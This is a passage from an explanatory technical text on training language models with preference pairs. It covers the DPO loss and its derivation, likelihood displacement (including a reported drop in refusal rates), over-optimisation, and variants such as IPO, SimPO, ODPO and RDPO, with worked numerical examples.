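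### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Geng and colleagues built preference pairs without a judge. For the original Tülu 3 pairs, GPT-4o scored answers from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts but took every chosen answer from a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. As a check, they compared their labels with GPT-4o's judgements, which favoured the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs, so about one label in five was wrong by that standard.

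DPO on the cheap pairs, which were labelled by model size, raised the 8-billion-parameter starting model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs gave 63.0, and replacing the size-based labels with GPT-4o's gave 62.9. The model trained on the cheap pairs also scored well above the 3B model that wrote the chosen answers, which averages 57.5.

Preference pairs can improve a model even when both answers come from weaker models, which is hard to achieve by imitation. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, on such pairs. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

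In a deliberately artificial experiment, preference pairs gave a direction of change but no indication of where to stop. Before further training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairing answers that both had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. A label such as "this answer has three headings" would have included the target number.

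Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the effect for logistic regression, a simple classifier that a direction in space describes completely. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines between the true direction and those of the stronger and weaker teachers, and $\alpha_0$ the same for the student. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's answers can improve it if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n,$$

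where $n$ measures how far the errors left after subtracting one teacher from the other line up with the student's own errors. Suppose the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 and the student 0.8. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can improve as long as $n$ is below 0.09, even though it is better than both teachers. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, and $n$ is usually close to zero. Training also has to stop before the student picks up the teachers' errors. Language models that learned from similar text may share errors in ways the proof doesn't cover, so it explains the result without guaranteeing it elsewhere.

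Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a 1-to-5 scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse than it was before training. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because DPO lowered the probability of rejected answers that were already much better than the model's own.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, describes using the same approach at a larger scale. Further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but pairing that reasoning with worse responses gave a useful training signal. Some of Geng's co-authors work at the Allen Institute for AI, which also developed Olmo 3, so this is not an independent replication.

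### Ratings and comparisons as measurements

In *Peering Through Preferences*, ties account for most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. More serious conflicts, where the two methods gave opposite winners, occurred in 14.2% of the pairs that people judged. Both methods gave a winner in only 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between annotators, because different people gave the ratings and the comparisons. Wang and colleagues' annotators made both judgements in one sitting with both answers in view, and the gap in their ratings correlated closely with the strength of their preference (0.90). Seeing the answers together also seems to matter in itself. When annotators in *Peering Through Preferences* rated two answers side by side, their ratings ordered the answers differently from the separate ratings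 58% of the time, about as often as direct comparisons did.

Comparisons can also pick up differences too small for a rating scale. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, Wang and colleagues' annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Pairs built from those ratings would leave out these cases.

None of this applies to scores from a fixed program. A toxicity classifier gives an answer the same score whichever answer it is paired with, so pairs built from its scores can't contradict its own comparisons, though they can still contradict a person's.

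Whether ratings or comparisons make better training data depends partly on how the results are judged. *Peering Through Preferences* trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People judged the picks against a reference model's answers. When the judges compared answers directly, the win rate rose from 33.9% for a random pick to 39.2% with the ratings-based model and 45.1% with the comparison-based one. When the judges gave ratings instead, the gains were similar, at 5.0 points for the ratings-based model and 4.3 for the comparison-based one.

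Wang and colleagues ran a closer test by training 70-billion-parameter reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same responses. They measured how often each model scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test pairs:

| Training data | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
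| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The difference between 93.0% and 92.7% is probably noise. The larger drop came from discarding the strength of preference, and giving stronger preferences more weight recovered most of it. Wang and colleagues also found that pairs converted from ratings were less effective for this kind of reward model than direct comparisons. So it's worth recording how much better the preferred answer is, and it makes sense to ask annotators who are already reading two answers for both ratings and a comparison.

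### When the rejected answer has to be invented

In all the cases so far, the developer could generate a second answer and find someone or something to judge it. With a shop's purchase log, a model can easily suggest another CD, but only the customer knows how they would have rated it.

Li and colleagues' recommendation task has this problem. They used data from Amazon customers with at least ten recorded interactions and sampled 4,096 training examples. The model writes the name of an item to recommend, and a separate program ranks the whole catalogue by similarity to that text.

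Each purchase history has only one rated item, so RosePO, a recommendation method based on DPO, samples other items from the catalogue as the rejected answers. In the main experiment, RosePO did worse than plain SFT. Li and colleagues attribute this to the sampled rejections. The customer may never have seen the sampled item and might have liked it, in which case training pushes the model away from a good recommendation.

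This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. The customer probably wouldn't want most items drawn at random from a large catalogue, and the model may learn little from items that are so easy to reject, as Jin and colleagues found with unlikely text. RosePO differs from SFT in other ways, including how it handles uncertainty about each user.

The goal-conditioned models, which used the ratings directly, did best. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version with plain-language threshold goals scored 1.49% on NDCG@10, against 0.86% for SFT. Assuming the usual formula and one correct item per customer, NDCG@10 is 100% when the right item is first in the list, 29% when it is tenth and zero when it is lower. An average of 1.49% therefore means that the right item reached the top ten for at most 52 of the 1,000 test customers, compared with at most 30 for SFT. The reported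 spread of ±0.05 covers only variation between random seeds, not the choice of test customers. The ranking of methods may well hold up, but it depends on the record purchases of a few dozen people.

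## Training on pairs with direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model online to earn a high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the same objective as RLHF. In the paper's test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a standard RLHF method. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

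### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

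Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores in the invented log were rewards on this scale, people would prefer B's better answer 61% of the time (a gap of 0.45) and A's 51% of the time (a gap of 0.05).

The second ingredient is the RLHF objective from the first section, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, it can take another form:

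$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and does not depend on the model under training. The objective is therefore highest when the remaining KL divergence is zero, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Suppose B's two answers were the only possible ones and the reference model gave each a probability of 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best model would give the better answer 98.9% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ only 61% of the time.

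Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only probabilities from the two language models. Putting the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible gives the DPO loss for a better response $y_w$ and a worse response $y_l$:

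$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The cancellation is why both responses must answer the same prompt. It also means that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best model. For example, subtracting 0.5 from both of A's scores, as in the first section, would leave $\pi^*$ unchanged. So under this objective a developer does not need to record whether a prompt's answers were both excellent or both poor, although $\pi^*$ does depend on the size of the gap between their rewards.

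### What a training step does

The quantity $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the response's implicit reward, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin. Training usually starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards start at zero and the loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.693.

If training on one pair with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the better answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the worse answer's by 3, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474. The better answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the worse one is about a twentieth as likely.

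The gradient shows how strongly each pair pulls on the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The part in square brackets pushes the probability of the better answer up and that of the worse one down. The factor in front of it is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, and 0.62 at a margin of -0.5, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. At a margin of 5 the factor is below 0.01, so pairs that the model already separates widely barely affect training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

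With a small $\beta$, the model has to move further to reach a given margin and get the same reduction in loss. A margin of 0.5 requires the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to grow by a factor of about 148 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only 2.7 when $\beta = 0.5$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 elsewhere, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. According to Lambert, developers took a while to find suitable data and settings after DPO's release in May 2023, and the right learning rates were surprisingly low.

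### Large and small gaps count alike

The loss does not include quality scores. In the invented log, A's pair (0.95 over 0.90) and B's pair (0.85 over 0.40) both start with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. If both reach a margin of 0.5, each has a loss of 0.474. Jin and colleagues point out that their formula for the value of an update, which includes the scores, reduces to ordinary DPO if every better answer scores +1 and every worse answer −1.

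With the scores as rewards, the best model under the RLHF objective would have a margin of 0.05 on A and 0.45 on B. A DPO run that reaches 0.5 on both is therefore about right for B, but its margin on A is ten times the best value.

Repeated human comparisons would give the margin a finite target. If 61 out of 100 people preferred B's better answer, the average loss over their judgements would be lowest at a margin of $\log(61/39)$, about 0.45. But a developer who builds pairs from scores gets the same winner every time. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. The next section covers losses that take the size of the gap into account.

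### Likelihood displacement

DPO controls only the difference between the two log-probabilities. In the worked pair, the better answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the worse one's fell by 3. Suppose instead that the better answer's falls by 2 and the worse one's falls by 7. The margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 7) = 0.5 and the loss is again 0.474, but the better answer is now about a seventh as likely as before. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to one, other responses have become more likely, and the pair contains no information about whether they are good.

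Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss is also falling. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used statements that a model had to agree or disagree with in a single token. They first ran SFT on the preferred tokens and then DPO on just one prompt. This table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

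| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
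| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, probability shifted to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space before it. When they had similar meanings, some of the probability shifted to tokens with the opposite meaning.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each next token by taking the dot product of an internal vector, which represents the text so far, and that token's own vector. Let the token vectors be (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.5, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes", where the first number represents how affirmative the word is and the second how emphatic. To prefer "No" over "Never", DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the difference between them, (0.5, −1). A step of that size changes the score of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by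 −1.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, they become 0.73, 0.03 and 0.25. "No" has gone from 8 times to 28 times as likely as "Never", as the loss requires. But because "Never" is more negative than "No", the step away from "Never" also moves the internal vector towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for single-token responses. For longer responses, they find that similarity between the model's internal vectors for the two answers also matters. Their theory assumes that these vectors can be trained freely, which is not true in real models, so they tested the prediction separately.

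#### When both answers are good

Pairs of similar answers are common in real data. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. Both models refused less often after training, even though the preferred response in these pairs was always a refusal. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

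In the invented log, A's pair has this form, because both answers are good. If their wording is also similar, DPO may lower the probability of the 0.95 answer along with that of the 0.90 one. Answers with close scores aren't necessarily similar, though, since even very different answers can have the same score.

Displacement is not always harmful. Razin and colleagues note that many developers have improved general instruction-following with DPO, so displacement may often be benign there. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also describes DPO as improving the model's answers despite displacement. The risk seems greatest when a narrow property such as refusal determines whether an answer is acceptable, and the two answers in most pairs don't differ in that property.

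#### What it looks like in training logs

Detecting displacement requires looking at the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses separately. The loss and the margin are the same in both versions of the worked pair, but the rewards are +0.2 and −0.3 in the first version and −0.2 and −0.7 in the second. A negative average reward for the preferred responses means that they have become less likely than they were under the reference model.

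*ACPO* (2026) shows the typical curves in models that process images as well as text. Under ordinary DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose briefly and then declined steadily, while that of the rejected ones fell throughout. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes this general decline from two other patterns. In "squeezing", probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident in, while both logged answers become less likely. In "valley collapse", training disproportionately lowers the probability of already unlikely responses. None of these curves show whether the responses that became more likely are better or worse, so somebody still has to generate answers and read or score them.

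#### Remedies

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of each response, giving $H(y_w)$ and $H(y_l)$, and calculate

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l) - \|H(y_w)\|^2.$$

A higher CHES score (for "centered hidden embedding similarity") means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. Computing it takes one pass over the data and no training. Razin and colleagues trained on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The preferred answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, another measure of similarity, did not predict displacement.

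In the refusal experiment, refusal rates rose when training used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. This remedy is expensive because it discards at least 85% of the pairs a developer has paid to generate and judge.

Another remedy takes less compute. It keeps all the pairs and adds an SFT term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the loss. The better answer's log-probability differs by 4 between the two versions of the worked pair, so their losses are no longer equal. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 4 higher for the version with displacement. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

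Cal-DPO gives each answer a target of its own. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) writes its loss as

$$-\log\sigma(\rho_w - \rho_l) + \left(\rho_w - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\rho_l + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are a gain of 5 for the better answer and a loss of 5 for the worse one. The squared terms add up to 13 for the first version of the worked pair and 53 for the second.

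Researchers continue to propose other solutions. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two answers constant. ACPO holds the preferred answer's reward roughly steady and mainly lowers the rejected answer's reward. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective with other measures of distance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, instead of following the gradient of the margin.

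*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) is the most relevant to a log with small gaps. Its method, MixDPO, uses difficult pairs for SFT instead of discarding them. In the invented log, that could mean SFT on A's 0.95 answer and DPO on B's pair. MixDPO did better than both Cal-DPO and an added SFT term when training LLaMA-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The results for MixDPO and ACPO each come from the paper that proposed the method, so there is little basis yet for ranking the newer remedies.

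### Over-optimisation on a fixed dataset

Training for too long can make a model worse, even if the preferred answers remain likely. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models on UltraFeedback. After each epoch, or full pass over the data, they compared the models' answers with those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped well below its peak.

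Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not select the best checkpoint. The held-out loss measures whether the model separates two existing answers, while the win rate measures the quality of the answers it writes. A developer can instead save several checkpoints, generate answers to held-out prompts with each, and score those answers. This requires generating some new text, but the training data stay fixed.

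#### Why coverage matters

According to the theory, over-optimisation comes from responses that are rare or absent in the data. DPO effectively fits a reward to the pairs and then maximises it as if it were accurate everywhere. The estimated reward for a rare response may be far too high, and nothing in the loss corrects for that uncertainty.

Barla and colleagues measure how well the data cover a model $\pi$ with

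$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that the logged responses came from. Imagine one prompt with three possible answers, which make up 60%, 39% and 1% of the data. If the best model always gives the first answer, its $C$ is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A model that always gives the third has a $C$ of 100. A cautious method can have a guarantee that depends only on the 1.7, so it needs good data only about the answers that a good model would give. The guarantee for DPO depends on the largest $C$ of any possible model, which is 100 here. It therefore needs good data about bad and unusual answers too, if only to rule them out.

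#### Caution through disagreement

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, adds caution by favouring responses that are likely under every one of several models. It divides the pairs into separate parts and trains a LoRA adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then takes the lowest probability that any adapter gives each possible response, after a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results. Suppose, leaving out the correction, that two adapters give one answer probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, and another answer 0.15 and 0.12. The first answer has the higher average, but PEPO makes the second six times as likely as the first because it compares only the lowest probabilities, 0.02 and 0.12.

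They prove that PEPO needs only the weaker form of coverage, even when the source of the logged responses is unknown. Earlier cautious methods needed to know the source or have a reference model similar to it. Assuming that similarity would be reasonable for the toxicity data in Li, Dong and colleagues' study, where the model wrote the responses itself. The assumption fails for UltraFeedback, which includes answers from GPT-4 and other models.

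The proof covers only a tabular setting, with a finite list of prompts and responses and a separate probability for each. The number of pairs the guarantee requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. A thousand possible responses would contribute a factor of a million, and a language model has far more. So the theorem gives a reason to expect caution to help, but developers can't use it to work out how many pairs are enough.

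With two or three adapters, depending on the model, PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off. Using too many adapters made results worse because each had less data. At each method's best epoch, PEPO's win rate against the starting model was 76.1% for the Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral-7B. DPO with an SFT term reached 69.7% and 72.4%, and χ²PO, which adds a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, reached 70.7% and 82.8%. PEPO generates text more slowly than DPO because it has to run all its adapters.

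### IPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO

Many researchers have instead changed the DPO loss itself. *InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) describes a general objective in which a model maximises $\Psi(q)$ minus the usual KL penalty, where $q$ is the probability that people prefer its answer to one from the reference model. DPO corresponds to $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Raising $q$ from 99% to 99.9% increases $\Psi$ by 2.31, slightly more than the 2.20 gained by raising it from 50% to 90%.

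Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$, so those improvements are worth 0.009 and 0.4. Its loss gives the difference in log-probability changes a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5. The changes in the worked pair, +2 and −3, differ by 5, so IPO would stop there, while DPO would keep widening the gap. Changes of −2 and −7 also meet the target, so IPO does not prevent displacement, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too. A's pair and B's pair also have the same target, whatever their scores.

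SimPO removes the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token. Without a reference model to subtract, longer answers would otherwise be at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the total. SimPO also requires the better answer to win by a fixed amount, $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

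where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This saves the memory and computation of a second model but gives up the explicit anchor to the starting point.

AlphaDPO builds on SimPO and adjusts the required margin for each pair. It brings back the reference model to measure how far the current model has already separated the two answers, and requires a larger margin where the separation is above average. A setting called $\alpha$ controls the strength of the adjustment, and when $\alpha$ is zero, the method is the same as SimPO. The adjustment depends only on the models' probabilities, so AlphaDPO, like IPO and SimPO, does not use the quality scores.

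#### Do the variants beat plain DPO?

Jin and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives before choosing a loss for their own method. The task was to write product reviews in the style of particular Amazon customers. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated review shares with the customer's real one, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both.

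| Method | Films and TV, ROUGE-1 | Films and TV, ROUGE-L | CDs and vinyl, ROUGE-1 | CDs and vinyl, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.355 | 0.154 | 0.371 | 0.165 |
| IPO | 0.252 | 0.117 | 0.161 | 0.089 |
| CPO | 0.320 | 0.137 | 0.359 | 0.159 |
| KTO | 0.352 | 0.156 | 0.364 | 0.166 |
| ORPO | 0.345 | 0.153 | 0.354 | 0.164 |

CPO and ORPO both include an SFT term, and KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad. DPO had the highest ROUGE-1 on both tasks, and KTO was very slightly ahead on ROUGE-L. Jin and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and did not test SimPO or AlphaDPO. They also don't describe how they tuned each method, and IPO's result on CDs is so low that an unsuitable setting seems more likely than a basic flaw in the method.

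The choice of pairs made a much larger difference than the choice of loss, except for IPO. In Jin and colleagues' main experiments, an SFT model scored 0.367 on ROUGE-1 for writing research abstracts. Further training with DPO, using each author's real abstract as the better answer and a random answer from the base model as the worse one, lowered this to 0.249. Using the same loss on pairs with a wide score gap, and giving extra weight to those the model ranked wrongly, raised it to 0.448. The pairs were also selected using ROUGE scores, which probably favoured them in this test. Still, a developer whose DPO run fails should consider checking the pairs before trying another loss.

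## Preference methods that use scores or single responses

Plain DPO ignores the size of the score gap between two responses and can't use unpaired responses. In the invented log, it treats A's pair (0.95 over 0.90) and B's pair (0.85 over 0.40) alike and leaves out four of the ten responses. Several methods fix one or both problems by changing the loss.

### Adding the score gap to DPO

DPO with an offset (ODPO), which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtracts a number from the margin before computing the loss. If $m$ is the DPO margin and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the better and worse answers, then

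$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f(s_w - s_l),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. With $\alpha = 0$ this is plain DPO.

The simplest choice is to use the gap itself as the offset, with $\alpha = 1$, which gives offsets of 0.05 for A and 0.45 for B. At the start of training, the losses are then 0.72 for A and 0.94 for B, instead of 0.69 for both, and B's pair gets about 19% more weight in the gradient than A's.

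For their main experiments, Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the gap, which gives offsets of −3.00 for A and −0.80 for B. Both are negative, so the loss requires less separation than plain DPO does, and much less for A. The starting weights are 0.048 for A and 0.310 for B, compared with 0.5 for both under DPO. With scores between 0 and 1, the logarithmic offset mainly reduces the weight of pairs with small gaps.

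An offset shifts the loss but doesn't give it a minimum, so the loss still falls as the margin grows, and long training can take A's margin far past 0.05. The loss also still depends only on the margin, so the offset doesn't prevent likelihood displacement.

#### Sentiment, toxicity and summaries

In the sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively. They sampled two continuations per prompt and used a sentiment classifier's scores to build the pairs. These are the averages at $\beta = 0.5$, with the KL divergence from the starting model:

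| Training pairs | Reward, DPO | Reward, ODPO | KL, DPO | KL, ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4.13 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 32.32 | 18.73 |

ODPO earned more reward with less drift at every size. Amini and colleagues also varied $\beta$ and looked for runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL. ODPO produced all of these runs with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and two thirds of them with 7,500. When they used the gap itself instead of its logarithm, the model had to drift more than twice as far (a KL of about 1 instead of 0.4) to reach a reward of 0.8.

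The toxicity experiment trained GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, using 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up. Such a sudden improvement is odd, so part of the difference may come from the training settings rather than the amount of data.

The evidence on human scores is weaker. When the methods were trained on Reddit summaries that people had rated on a 7-point scale, GPT-4 judged ODPO's summaries better than DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above half.

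### Ratings as a second source of evidence

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, arrive at almost the same loss from a different starting point. They assume that the log contains both comparisons and ratings, and that the ratings may be wrong. Their method, RDPO, adds the rating $\hat r$ to the hidden reward $r$ in the RLHF objective, with a weight of $\beta/\beta_1$. The best model is then

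$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta_1}\right),$$

and the same steps that lead to DPO give

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\right).$$

This is ODPO with the plain gap and $\alpha = \beta/\beta_1$. A small $\beta_1$ means high trust in the ratings. With $\beta = 0.1$, the offsets for A and B are 0.05 and 0.45 when $\beta_1 = 1/10$, and 0.2 and 1.8 when $\beta_1 = 1/40$.

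A variant called ML-RDPO keeps the comparison and the rating in separate terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(m) + \frac{(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - m)^2}{2V}.$$

$V$ is the assumed variance of the error in the rating gap. The squared term gives the margin a finite target. With $V = 0.01$, the value Viano and colleagues used, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.055 for A and 0.454 for B, which is very close to the true gaps. With $V = 1$, it is lowest at margins of 0.44 and 0.77, because the comparison term then has more weight. If a pair has no ratings, the developer can drop its squared term. Distilled DPO, an earlier method, uses only the squared term.

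#### The claimed statistical gain

Viano and colleagues prove bounds on how far each method falls short of the best model. For ML-RDPO, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\max}\,\min\{e^{R}R^2,\; R^2 + V\}}{N}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $N$ is the number of pairs, $R$ is the largest possible hidden reward, and $C^{\max}$ is the coverage measure from the previous section for the worst-covered model. Known guarantees for methods that use only comparisons grow exponentially with $R$. If $R = 5$ and $V = 1$, the two terms in the braces are about 3,710 and 26, so by this bound the ratings reduce the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 140.

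The reason is that preference rates barely change once the reward gap is large. People prefer the better response 99.3% of the time at a reward gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6. It takes a great many comparisons to tell those two gaps apart, while a reasonably accurate rating distinguishes them at once. For a reward range of 1, the terms are 2.7 and $1 + V$, and the gain is small.

RDPO has a similar guarantee, which is at most a constant factor worse than DPO's, however bad the ratings are. But this requires setting $\beta_1$ from the true error of the ratings, which a developer doesn't know. Both guarantees still depend on $C^{\max}$. An extra penalty would remove this dependence in theory if the logged responses came from the reference model, but it could make training numerically unstable.

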